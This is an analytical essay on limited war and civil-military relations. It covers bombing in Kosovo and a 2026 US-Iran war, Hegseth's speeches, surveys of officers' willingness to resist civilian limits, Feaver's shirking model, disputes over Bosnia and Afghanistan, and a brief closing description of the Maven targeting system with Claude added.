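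Early events supported Short's view. Serbian forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians in the opening weeks, and more than 800,000 by the end. NATO responded by sending more aircraft and widening the target list, and in May it attacked the electricity grid. Milošević accepted terms on 3 June, and NATO stopped bombing a week later, after 78 days. The bombing killed about 500 civilians, while NATO lost nobody to enemy fire.

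Why Milošević gave in is still disputed. The bombing was hurting Serbia's economy and his supporters' businesses, and he may have expected worse. Russia, his main diplomatic backer, had begun to press him to accept. NATO governments were talking more openly about a ground invasion. The separatists' attacks near the Albanian border forced some Serbian units into the open. NATO had also softened its terms, dropping its demand that its troops have free passage throughout Yugoslavia and agreeing to put Kosovo under the United Nations.

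All of this happened within a few weeks, so we cannot separate the causes by timing. The damage on the ground helps a little, because investigators later found far fewer wrecked tanks than NATO had claimed. That makes it unlikely that Milošević yielded because his army in Kosovo was beaten. Pressure on Serbia itself and the loss of Russian support look more important. If so, Kosovo fits poorly with Robert Pape's finding that punishment rarely works.

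Short may have been right that heavier bombing at the start would have brought peace sooner and spared some of the refugees. But NATO had nineteen members, and several would probably have refused to bomb Belgrade's power stations in March, so the practical alternative to a gradual campaign may have been no campaign. Those members agreed to the strikes in May because the gentler campaign had failed and the expulsions had shocked their voters.

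Kosovo refutes the claim that gradual bombing cannot produce a settlement. It is weaker evidence about Vietnam, because Milošević was giving up a province and could expect to stay in power, at least for a while, whereas Johnson wanted Hanoi to abandon the unification of its country.

### Hegseth's two speeches

Pete Hegseth, a former infantry platoon leader, became defence secretary in January 2025 and now uses the title secretary of war. In two speeches that year, he drew on both halves of the lesson American officers had taken from Vietnam.

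Hegseth gave the first speech on 30 September 2025 to hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's transcript, *Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*, he rejected "stupid rules of engagement" and promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters". In place of those rules he offered common sense, "maximum lethality" and the authority for troops to act, which he said was all he had ever wanted as a platoon leader.

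Hegseth also told the officers that the United States had won only one major war since 1947, the 1991 war against Iraq. He credited the victory to Reagan's military build-up and to the Vietnam veterans who ran the campaign and had said "never again" to mission creep. He described the war as "a limited mission with overwhelming force and a clear end state", and added that war should be fought sparingly and with clear aims.

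Hegseth developed that side of the argument in the second speech, on 6 December 2025 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he described Operation Midnight Hammer, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites that June, as modelled on Weinberger's doctrine because it applied force decisively without starting a long war. He criticised a generation of Republicans for "rudderless wars in the Middle East" and said the administration would avoid undefined wars, regime change and nation building.

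Both speeches follow from the belief that politicians wasted soldiers' lives in Vietnam. Hegseth took up Sharp's remedy at Quantico and Weinberger's in California. A government can adopt both, and he evidently saw no conflict between them.

Limited aims and unrestricted force conflict once a war has begun. A limited aim restricts the use of force because some targets are worth more to the attacker intact. If the aim is a settlement, someone on the other side has to survive to sign it and keep enough authority to enforce it. Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality" gives a commander no reason to spare that person. He also told officers that victory was the "only acceptable end state". Bush could stop the Gulf War in 1991 because he had achieved a modest aim. A government that has achieved only part of its aim, and has ruled out anything short of victory, will be tempted to keep fighting.

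The speeches also differ in that Weinberger's tests would restrict politicians' decisions to go to war, while the Quantico speech would loosen the rules for the troops who fight. It presents those rules as imposed by civilians, although in Afghanistan it was a general, McChrystal, who had tightened them.

Some limits are also legal. In the December speech Hegseth defended the administration's attacks on suspected drug boats. He said he had made the decisions himself at first but had since handed them to military commanders. The first attack, on 2 September, included a second strike that killed two survivors. Some Democrats called it a war crime. Hegseth answered that the survivors could still have been in the fight. The laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so if his critics have the facts right, no defence secretary could have lifted the limit.

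### The Iran war from February to December 2026

Less than three months after Hegseth praised Weinberger, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An air strike on the opening night killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. His son Mojtaba, who is at least as hardline according to Just Security, succeeded him.

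The official military aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and the factories that made them, its navy, its nuclear programme and its ability to support armed groups abroad. President Donald Trump and other leaders also spoke of changing the regime. Iran responded by attacking American bases and neighbouring countries, and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy supplies normally pass. Reopening the strait then became another American aim. According to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), by July the war over missiles and nuclear sites had become an open-ended fight over the strait.

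The fighting was intermittent. A ceasefire on 7 April ended nearly six weeks of combat, and Trump extended it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *As a Strait of Hormuz Standoff Grows* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of Epic Fury on 5 May, but Strachota and Kohut's *Stalemate* (2026) describes American ships still blockading Iranian ports in mid-May while Iranian and American forces clashed around the Strait of Hormuz.

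In June the two governments reached a preliminary agreement to end a war that had by then killed thousands of people. The agreement left the nuclear programme to later talks, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026). Tankers sailed again and the United States lifted its blockade on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). The deal collapsed within weeks. Trump announced new strikes on 2 August, and another truce that month left the strait in dispute, as the title of Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) suggests. *Iran Says Won’t Soften Demands As Trump Rejects Hormuz Offer* (Najafizada and Subramanian, 2026) reported that in late September Iran refused to soften its conditions for reopening the strait and Trump rejected its offer.

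At the start of December the strait was still closed and the American blockade was back in force. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the strait would stay shut until the United States met seven conditions. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, also reported this position in *Iran security chief* (2026). Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement. Pakistan, which had mediated the June deal, offered to try again.

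Trump put few limits on what aircraft could attack. They killed Iran's head of state in the first hours, and from July the administration deliberately targeted power, water, transport and communications. The rules of engagement that Hegseth had resented as a platoon leader mattered little, because there was no ground campaign. The main restraint was the refusal to send a large ground force. Bloomberg's *The U.S. Wants War Without Entanglement. It May Not Exist* (2026), written in the war's fourth week, lists speed, unilateral action and limited violence from a distance as the pillars of Trump's approach. By that description the Iran war was a limited war, despite the talk of untied hands.

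### The early blow, tried at last

The opening of the Iran war resembled the fast, heavy attack that American airmen had wanted to make on North Vietnam. It came without warning and hit the leadership and the armed forces together. American aircraft were soon flying over Iran almost freely, but the government in Tehran survived and kept fighting.

Just Security gives several reasons why the bombing of Iran did not cause a collapse. Shock depends on the rate of attack, and no air force can keep up the rate of the first night, because munitions and crews run short. An attacker therefore has to exploit the confusion quickly, and Washington had nothing ready to follow the bombing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, early strikes on the leadership made it easier for aircraft and troops to break up the Republican Guard. Authority in Iran was also spread across institutions, above all the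 Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, so when one man was killed, another replaced him.

Killing Khamenei also used up the kind of threat that Thomas Schelling wanted to hold in reserve. Once Iran's leaders believed the United States meant to destroy them anyway, they had little to gain by conceding, and the United States could threaten only more attacks like those they had already survived. Schelling's theory had done badly in Vietnam, but on this point it explains the Iran war better than the airmen's theory does.

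By August the campaign had turned into rounds of strikes with pauses between them, which the analysis in Just Security calls "gradualism", a term from American air doctrine. Officials chose gradualism in 1965 as a method of bargaining, whereas the United States drifted into it in 2026 after a large-scale attack had failed and interceptors and munitions were running low. Some gradual campaigns may therefore be a result of a war going badly rather than the cause, which is a reason for caution in blaming gradualism when a war fails.

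Iran's strategy was also easy to sustain. Bombing could sink its ships and destroy its launchers and radars, which reduced the danger to tankers. But shipowners stay away if they think an attack is reasonably likely, so Iran needed only enough drones and missiles to keep them worried. American aircraft had met a similar problem on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where a few truckloads a day were enough to supply communist forces in the South.

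Supporters of the critique can answer that Trump withheld the decisive option, ground troops. They may be right that only troops could have overthrown the regime or taken control of its enriched uranium. But this option has to pass the same tests as an invasion of North Vietnam. Iran has more than 90 million people, and whoever took Tehran would have had to govern it or find someone who could, as the Americans learned in Baghdad. This answer also risks saving the critique by redefining it, since no government ever uses every means it has and there will always be some limit left to blame.

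### Powell's doctrine and Trump's way of war

Foreign Affairs' *Trump's Way of War* (2026), published two days into the war, called Trump's use of force "the anti–Powell Doctrine". Contrary to Powell's conditions, Trump attacked during negotiations, kept his objective vague, and acted without a vote in Congress and with little public debate. The essay argues that his earlier operations, from the Red Sea to Venezuela, showed the same preference for flexibility.

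A president who has never said exactly what he wants has the flexibility to declare success and leave, as Trump did after Midnight Hammer. But the enemy also decides when a war stops. After February, Trump repeatedly declared victory, as AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) noted in August, but Iran could still keep the strait closed. Bloomberg's essay had warned in March that repeated strikes can themselves become a form of entanglement.

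The "anti-Powell" label fits the war's aims and lack of public support better than the force used. Hitting a thousand targets in a day was hardly a half-hearted start. Whether the force was decisive in Powell's sense depends on the objective. It was probably enough to wreck Iran's navy and much of its missile force, but far too little to replace its government.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also leaves open whether Powell's approach was misconceived, given how Iraq and Afghanistan turned out. Kori Schake is more confident in the approach. Her history of the doctrine, which appeared in the autumn, condemns the war for failing the doctrine's tests. Both critics object to how the government decided to fight and what it was fighting for, and neither argument depends on whether the troops had their hands tied.

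Chris Gibson, an Army combat veteran and former Republican congressman, made the comparison in a Hoover Institution essay nearly six months into the Iran war. He thinks the war failed the test of last resort, because sanctions had crippled Iran's economy, huge protests had broken out in January, and Washington could have supported the opposition covertly. In the first week, American officials named different aims at different times. The administration did nothing beforehand to win over Congress or the public, whereas Bush had used the debate in Congress to build support for the Gulf War. Well under half of Americans supported the Iran war at the start, and more than two-thirds opposed it by the time Gibson wrote. Iran's leaders knew this, which weakened the American negotiators.

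Gibson nevertheless wanted the bombing to continue. He thought that leaving Iran in control of the strait would do too much harm to the world economy and American credibility, and that an advance on Tehran carried too many risks. He hoped that Iran's leaders would lose the will to fight or run short of drones and missiles faster than they could replace them. If that failed, he thought it prudent to plan for an invasion as a last resort. His essay shows how little the tests help once a government has gone to war without meeting them. He opposed the war and thinks it failed Weinberger's conditions, yet he recommended continuing it and planning for escalation, much as Johnson's advisers did when they weighed the consequences of losing South Vietnam.

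The administration made a more confident case. On 5 December 2026, back at the Reagan forum, Hegseth said that Midnight Hammer and Epic Fury would guarantee that Iran never had a nuclear weapon. He called Iran "militarily destroyed" and said the blockade was strangling its economy. Speaking of Islamist enemies generally, he said that Americans now "fight without tying a hand behind our back", as they had in the Second World War. Israel National News' *Hegseth* (2026) quotes both passages. Trump also defended the war at the Reagan library, after what AP's *Trump invokes Reagan as he defends Iran war, tariffs amid political setbacks* (2026) calls political setbacks. These included the November midterms, when voters punished Republicans over the war. Hegseth responded by calling the war "courageous and historic", according to Stewart's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran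 war* (2026).

Part of this defence is sound. The United States destroyed much of Iran's navy, air defences and missile force without the casualties of a ground war. A blockade also has an advantage over bombing, because it harms the enemy every day until the enemy gives way, while a government can endure an air raid and wait for the next. If the aim were only to keep Iran weak, a stalemate with the blockade in place might count as a success.

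The guarantee about nuclear weapons is much less convincing. Trump said in June 2025 that Midnight Hammer had "obliterated" Iran's programme, but eight months later the administration cited the same programme as a reason for a second, far larger war. In August, nobody outside Iran could verify where much of its enriched uranium was, and nobody can count it from the air. Hegseth's claim that Iran is militarily destroyed is also hard to reconcile with Iranian forces still keeping a strait closed on the day he made it.

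### Why none of these wars is a clean test

| | Gulf War, 1991 | Kosovo, 1999 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Free Kuwait | Get Serbian forces out of Kosovo | Destroy missiles, navy and nuclear programme; at times regime change; later, reopen Hormuz |
| Enemy | A massed army with no ally willing to fight for it | A small state fighting separatists, with Russian diplomatic support | A large state able to threaten shipping cheaply |
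| Bombing | Heavy from the first night | Gradual, with a growing target list | Heavy at first, then in bursts with pauses |
| Main political limits | No advance on Baghdad | No ground invasion; allies vetted targets | No large ground force |
| Outcome | Iraq expelled in about six weeks | Serbian withdrawal after 78 days | No settlement by early December |

The aims, the enemies and the limits all changed from one war to the next, and three wars are too few to determine how much each of these differences mattered. The bombing and the outcomes alone are therefore not enough to conclude that gradual bombing works about as well as heavy bombing.

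Presidents also set limits partly according to how dangerous or difficult they expect a war to be. Bush could give Schwarzkopf wide latitude because Moscow was cooperating and liberating Kuwait was a modest aim, which also made victory likely. Johnson imposed tight limits because he feared China, which was also helping North Vietnam keep fighting. Wars with looser limits would therefore tend to be won more often even if the limits had no effect on the outcome. Researchers studying the hamlets of South Vietnam had the same problem, but they could search thousands of hamlets for some that differed almost by chance, and there are too few wars to do the same.

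A war whose limits change partway through allows a better comparison, because at least the enemy stays the same. In July 2026, after more than four months of war, the Trump administration began attacking Iran's civilian infrastructure. Gibson thinks this increased popular support for the regime, though he also cites reports that hardship was demoralising Iranians. Iran did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. But the American aim had just shifted to the strait, the June agreement had just collapsed, and munitions were running down, so the effect of lifting the limit is hard to isolate.

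## How officers respond to political limits

Presidents set the limits on a war, but they rely on officers to estimate what each option would require and to carry out the chosen one. An officer who accepts the critique has a reason to use that role to prevent another Vietnam. Surveys since the 1970s suggest how many officers accept it, and the arguments in Washington over Bosnia and Afghanistan suggest how they act on it.

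### What the generals of Vietnam thought

In September 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, mailed a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in South Vietnam. He promised them anonymity, and about 110 (64 per cent) replied. He published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Frank Jones, a fellow of the Army War College who revisited the book in 2026, recounts that General Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, but Kinnard refused to tell him.

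The table gives some of the main answers, as reported by Jones, HistoryNet and a 2007 blog post, *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard*.

| Subject | Generals' answers |
|---|---|
| American objectives | 68% thought them less clear than they might have been, or "rather fuzzy" |
| Goals before 1969 | 43% thought them achievable, 51% did not |
| Search and destroy | 38% called the concept sound, 26% sound at first but not later, 32% not sound |
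| The enemy's will and determination | 56% said that Americans had not considered it enough |
| Was the war worth it? | 14% yes; 25% yes, but with a greater effort; 28% no; 25% said the United States should have sent only advisers |
| The South Vietnamese army in 1974 | 65% thought it at least adequate, 25% doubted that it could withstand a firm push |
| Newspaper coverage | 89% thought much or most of it irresponsible |

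These answers contradict the popular version of the critique. Fewer than half of the respondents thought the goals were achievable, and most had doubts about search and destroy, a method Westmoreland had chosen freely. One wrote that the country had been "committed to a military solution, without a firm military objective". Asked whether the war was worth it, only a quarter chose the answer closest to Admiral Sharp's view, that the effort should have been greater.

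History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* goes too far in concluding that the generals refute the idea that meddling civilians and a hostile press prevented a victory. A general who called the goals unachievable may have meant they were unachievable under Johnson's limits, and unclear objectives were largely Washington's fault. The generals were also nearly unanimous in criticising the press.

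The officers answered after the last American troops had left but before Saigon fell. Nearly two-thirds thought that the United States had ended its part in the war about right, and most gave the South Vietnamese army a better than even chance. Because they did not yet have a defeat to explain, their answers are less likely than later memoirs to be excuses, but some of them might have blamed the restraints more heavily a year later.

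### Advise or insist

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of universities in North Carolina, ran a large survey of officers and civilians about the gap between them. Most of the officers were too young to have fought in Vietnam. They included what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap* calls "elite military officers", those whom the services had picked for staff and war colleges or had just promoted to general or admiral.

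The researchers asked what part military leaders should play when the government is deciding whether to use force. For each of several matters, officers could answer that leaders should be neutral, advise, advocate a position, or insist on having their way. The historian Richard Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*, reports that half or more of the rising active-duty officers chose "insist" on four of them:

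- setting the rules of engagement;
- making sure that clear political and military goals exist;
- developing an exit strategy;
- deciding what kinds of units to send.

The list reads like a summary of the Weinberger and Powell doctrines. Kohn, who led the project with the political scientist Peter Feaver, thinks "insist" plainly meant trying to compel civilians to agree. Insisting on the rules of engagement is much harder to square with civilian control than insisting on a clear goal. Nobody can plan a campaign without knowing what it is for, so an officer who insists on a clear goal is asking politicians to do their own job. But an officer who insists on the rules of engagement is claiming a veto over one of the main ways political leaders keep a war limited, and about half of these officers made that claim.

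It is unclear whether Vietnam caused this. *Soldiers and Civilians*, Feaver and Kohn's book on the survey, describes a growing belief that officers should insist on their views. But nobody had put the same questions to officers before Vietnam, so the survey cannot establish how much opinion had changed. Officers had also resisted politicians long before the 1960s, as MacArthur did with Truman. Kohn's case for a change rests more on the subject of the disputes. He writes that during the Cold War the services mostly fought one another over budgets and weapons, whereas by the 1990s they were largely united and were arguing with civilians over whether and how to use force.

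The clearest link to Vietnam is how officers read McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty*, which Kohn describes as the history book that officers of the late 1990s read and discussed most. Many took it to mean that the Joint Chiefs of 1965 should have opposed Johnson publicly and resigned. McMaster had written only that they should have given their views frankly to the president, and to Congress when asked. These officers drew a stronger lesson than the book did, which suggests that they already believed it.

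### Surveys since 2014

In *Twice the Citizen*, Brooks and Grewal (2022) reanalysed the Triangle data, which covered 2,901 officers and cadets, and added a 2014 survey of 275 veterans and their own 2020 survey of 770 West Point cadets. In all three surveys, which span two decades and quite different groups, people who thought military culture superior to civilian culture were more likely to favour actions that weaken civilian control. These included appealing to the public over civilians' heads, insisting that civilians follow military advice, and reserving some decisions for the military. This is a correlation, however, and resentment of civilian decisions could just as easily cause a feeling of superiority as result from it.

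Cadets' answers are also a weak guide to what generals will do. *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (Winkie, 2020) describes research on more than 1,400 cadets. Jim Golby, an expert on civil-military relations, told Military Times that he was not surprised by mixed acceptance of the norms among a minority of young cadets. The lawyer Eugene Fidell called the survey's question about doubtful orders vague and said that what cadets would do when they received such an order was a separate question.

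Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* describes a survey of more senior officers. Between August 2020 and May 2021, 221 students at three war colleges answered it, most of them lieutenant colonels and colonels with about twenty years' service. Just over 87 per cent agreed that senior officers could disobey a lawful but immoral civilian order and still be loyal to a higher good. If they failed to talk a civilian leader out of such an order, 66 per cent said they would go around the chain of command, about 35 per cent would "slow-roll" it by carrying it out as slowly as possible, and one in five would actively work against it.

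These figures probably overstate how ready officers are to disobey. Only 18 per cent of the students replied, and those with strong views may have been more willing to reply. The question on disobedience opened with a remark by General Mark Milley in favour of "disciplined disobedience". The scenarios also told officers to assume great confidence that their own assessment was correct, which real officers can seldom know.

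The results are also weak evidence of resistance to restraint, because many of the orders would have removed limits. About 52 per cent of the officers said they would probably resign if civilians ordered attacks on the families of suspected terrorists, and 39 per cent if they ordered interrogations resembling torture. In a scenario modelled on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the war was unnecessary and its aims unachievable, 36 per cent said they would probably resign. These officers were defending the laws of war and refusing to fight a bad war, and few people who worry about military resistance to limits would object to their motives. But like officers who want looser rules of engagement, they believe that professional judgment can outweigh a lawful civilian decision.

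### Feaver's model

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains when officers act on such beliefs. It uses a principal-agent model, which economists developed for employers and workers. Civilian leaders are the principal, and they delegate tasks to the military, an agent that knows more about those tasks and has its own preferences. The military "works" when it does what civilians want, in the way they want it, and "shirks" when it pursues its own preferences. By this definition, an officer who puts in long hours to defeat a policy is shirking.

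In its simplest form, the model predicts that officers will shirk when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × cost of punishment

Suppose a general gains 10 units from getting his way and loses 50 if he is punished, for example by being removed from command. If civilians have a 10 per cent chance of catching him, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than 10, so he shirks. If closer supervision raises the chance to 30 per cent, the expected punishment is 15 and he obeys. The break-even point is 20 per cent.

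Civilians can reduce shirking by watching officers more closely, punishing them more severely, or promoting those who agree with them and so have less to gain from shirking. Each method has drawbacks. For example, close supervision takes time and slows operations, and promoting only officers who agree deprives a president of the advice he most needs.

Detection also deters little if civilians are afraid to act on it. Suppose a general who is a popular war hero gives a newspaper interview. If civilians are certain to notice it but would punish him only one time in ten, the expected punishment is again only 5. Feaver thought this helped explain civil-military relations in the 1990s, when President Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam, was in a poor position to discipline generals. A former official quoted by Kohn said that Clinton was "out-and-out afraid of them".

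The model has a weakness where officers are most sincere. A general who expects an order to waste thousands of lives sees so much to gain by stopping it that perhaps no threat to his career will deter him. The model weighs gain against threat in the same way for a general who merely wants a bigger budget, so it predicts resistance without distinguishing justified resistance from unjustified.

### Bosnia, 1992 and 1993

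Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, and Bosnian Serb forces besieged its capital, Sarajevo, and drove Muslims and Croats from large parts of the country. That August, Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, an assistant to Colin Powell, told a Senate committee that securing an aid route to Sarajevo would take 60,000 to 120,000 troops. Enforcing a ceasefire across the country might take about 400,000, nearly as many as the United States had in Vietnam in 1967.

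Powell made the argument publicly in September, while the first President Bush was still considering what to do about Bosnia. He told the *New York Times* that when people described an attack to him as limited, "they do not care whether you achieve a result or not". He followed this with his own article in October. Kohn thinks that Powell "essentially vetoed" intervention in Bosnia and managed the advice reaching civilians so that they saw only one alternative at a time.

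The argument continued under Clinton. Madeleine Albright, his ambassador to the United Nations, later wrote that Powell would explain what an operation could do and then add that it would need tens of thousands of troops, billions of dollars and an open-ended commitment. At a 1993 meeting, she asked him what the point was of having "this superb military" if the country could not use it. Powell wrote in his memoir that he thought he would have an aneurysm. He told her that American soldiers were not toys to move around a game board.

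Events in 1995 seemed to support Albright. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs for about two weeks, they came to terms within months, and a force of about 60,000, a third of it American, then kept the peace with hardly any fighting. But this force was policing an agreement all sides had signed, whereas McCaffrey had been asked about imposing one. The bombing also came as Croatian and Bosnian troops were winning on the ground, which they could not have done in 1992. The later success therefore does not show whether the 400,000 estimate was honest, padded or simply cautious.

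High estimates are an effective way to resist because, if civilians accept the estimate and stay out, nobody finds out how many troops the operation would have needed. In Feaver's terms, the chance of detection is close to zero. If the chance were 2 per cent and the punishment 50, the expected punishment would be 1, so even a slight preference for staying out would tempt a general to add a few divisions to the estimate.

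Powell's advice on Bosnia gave reluctant politicians a respectable reason to do what they already preferred, so "vetoed" is still too strong a word. Bush and his secretary of state had little desire to intervene, and Britain and France, which had peacekeepers there, opposed Clinton's early plans for bombing. Powell's advice would have been a veto only if a president had wanted to act and been unable to, and neither Bush nor Clinton tested that before Powell retired in September 1993.

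Suspicion between civilian and military leaders persisted during the 1995 bombing in Bosnia. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, that the Air Force was running out of targets. According to Kohn, Holbrooke and the secretary of state thought he was lying. Kohn lists the military's priorities when American troops went in as arriving in overwhelming strength, setting a deadline for leaving, having robust rules of engagement, keeping the mission narrow and, fifth, rebuilding Bosnia as a viable country.

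### Afghanistan, 2009

In the dispute over Afghanistan, the generals wanted more troops for a war already under way. In August 2009 General McChrystal sent Washington an assessment warning that the war might fail without them, and President Barack Obama began a long review of the strategy. Both sides had Vietnam in mind. In October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials were reading a book on how Johnson's advisers had led him into Vietnam, while officers recommended Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*.

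Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) gives the fullest account of the options. McChrystal offered about 10,000 more troops to train Afghans, 40,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign, or 85,000 for a larger one. Nobody thought 85,000 troops were available, and the commanders considered 10,000 too few, so Obama complained that they had given him only one real choice. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower effort against al-Qaeda. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked out a plan for about 20,000 troops that combined training with raids. By Woodward's account, the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, tried to keep the plan from reaching the White House, and Obama had to demand it.

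The argument had meanwhile become public. Woodward published McChrystal's assessment in the *Washington Post* in September. Asked in London on 1 October whether he could support a plan like Biden's, McChrystal said no. Such statements matter because voters trust officers. Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, found that officers' stated support or opposition measurably changes public opinion about using force. Their *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), based on nearly 12,000 interviews, was more cautious, concluding that senior officers can nudge opinion under certain conditions. Even a small shift may affect a president's decision when every option is unpopular with some people.

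Obama decided to send 30,000 troops and announced on 1 December that they would start coming home in July 2011. He also dictated written terms for the mission and asked his senior military and civilian advisers to confirm that they would support it. In Feaver's model, these steps make later shirking easier to detect.

Risa Brooks, the political scientist who wrote *Twice the Citizen* with Grewal, examines the review in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). She thinks the commanders played down the political obstacles to counterinsurgency and would not seriously consider other ways of protecting the United States from terrorists, which was Obama's main aim. But they seemed dismayed when people said they were boxing him in. In 2019 McChrystal reflected that perhaps he should have avoided the controversy and managed with fewer troops. He added that as a "technician" he had needed the larger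 number to achieve his objectives.

His defence is partly persuasive. In March 2009 Obama had approved a strategy that included counterinsurgency, and McChrystal was working out what it required. If the president wanted something smaller, he had to change the mission, which was the purpose of the review. *The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to Brooks and other critics, finds little evidence of shirking and notes that Obama's generals accepted less than they had asked for. That is true of the final decision, but it does not excuse Mullen if, as Woodward reports, he tried to withhold Cartwright's plan from the president, who could not choose an option he had not seen.

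McChrystal had also tightened the rules on air strikes that summer. He readily accepted restraint when it was part of his own plan for winning, but resisted a limit on troops that came from outside it. He and many others applied the lesson of Vietnam more as a belief that soldiers should decide which limits were acceptable in a war than as an objection to limits themselves.

### Huntington and Cohen

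Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) makes the best-known argument for leaving military operations to officers. Huntington wanted a military strong enough to win wars without endangering the government. Under his solution, "objective control", civilians decide whether to go to war and for what purpose, and officers plan and run the operations. Officers stay out of politics entirely, and in return civilians respect their autonomy. Huntington thought this would produce expert, obedient officers, and that civilian meddling in military matters would draw officers into politics.

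Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, wrote in an article that Brooks quotes that officers have learned this model since they were lieutenants. The model gives the critique of the Vietnam War its moral force. If choosing targets is military work, then President Johnson overstepped his role when he chose them at lunch meetings.

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen disputes the idea that civilian leaders should leave the fighting of a war to their generals. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, four civilians who led their countries through major wars. All four asked their generals for reasons, sought other opinions, compared results with predictions and dismissed commanders who failed. Cohen calls this relationship an "unequal dialogue" in which both sides speak frankly but the civilian has the last word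 on any subject, including how the war is fought. He thinks Johnson's mistake was to fuss over targets without seriously questioning Westmoreland's strategy in the South, where most of the war took place.

The two disagree most about whether political and military decisions can be separated. In a war for unlimited aims the line is fairly clear, since most ways of weakening the enemy serve the purpose. In a limited war a single air strike can bring in another country or wreck a negotiation. Whether to bomb a railway near the Chinese border in 1965 was a military decision because it affected supplies and a political one because it affected Beijing. Huntington's division offers no good way to assign it. Brooks adds that Huntington's model discourages officers from thinking about politics, which may lead commanders to see themselves as technicians.

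Cohen's evidence has its own bias, because he chose four unusually gifted and mostly successful leaders. Ordinary presidents may question their generals badly. Robert McNamara asked his generals many questions, but questioning helps only if the civilian knows which answers matter and changes course when they are poor. Huntington's rule at least protects an army from a confident civilian who lacks military expertise.

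The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) takes the middle position that officers have to earn autonomy by giving advice civilians can trust. This is more useful than either rule alone, since a president has good reason to supervise a general more closely if the general's last three forecasts were wrong. For limited wars, though, Cohen has the better argument. The restraints exist to serve political purposes, so they lose their justification if the president stops asking how the fighting affects those purposes.

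### Warning and obstruction

Officers can make a strong case to their critics that saying nothing would be a failure of duty, because they know more than most politicians about what force can do and their troops will die if a plan is bad. The Strategy Bridge's *Blue Whales and Tiger Sharks* argues that because officers are responsible for the lives of those who carry out a limited war, they must join the discussion as early as possible, before politicians settle the policy.

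Kohn accepts that officers have a duty to warn civilian leaders, but not a right to have their advice followed. In his view, civilian control includes "the right of civilians to be wrong", and an officer who has given honest advice must carry out any lawful decision. He rejects even resignation in protest, because it uses the military's prestige against the elected government. Others allow a quiet resignation in extreme cases. Golby's article in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2015) focuses instead on whether officers gave candid advice before the decision. That is the better focus, since a resignation usually comes too late to improve the plan.

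A general who says that an operation needs 400,000 troops may be giving advice or obstructing. The two can look the same from outside, but they differ in what else the general does.

| Subject | Candid advice | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Troop estimates | Gives a range and the assumptions behind it, and says what a smaller force could achieve | Gives one high figure chosen to end the discussion |
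| Options | Develops options the officer dislikes as carefully as the one he prefers | Surrounds the preferred option with others that nobody could choose |
| Timing | Reports real delays and their causes | Slows the work until the decision lapses |
| Public statements | Answers Congress truthfully when asked | Campaigns or leaks before the president decides |

Civilians can partly check officers' estimates by asking a second staff for its own estimate, asking what would have to be true for half the force to be enough, and comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. Cartwright's plan for Afghanistan was valuable partly because it came from another senior officer, who could judge the first estimate as an equal.

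When officers give high troop estimates, civilian leaders do better to check the figures than to punish the officers. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly called the figure "wildly off the mark", and the administration sent far fewer. Like McCaffrey's estimate in 1992, Shinseki's was a large round number from an army that did not want the job, but the force that went to Iraq proved too small to keep order. Officers who saw Shinseki rebuked had less reason to give an honest estimate the next time a president wanted a low one.

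## AI models as military planners: policy and experiments

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

Officers can resist a political limit through the estimates and options they prepare for a president. American forces now prepare some of that material with AI, mainly with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on the map, and another program proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than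 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Palantir later added Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Officers can ask it questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

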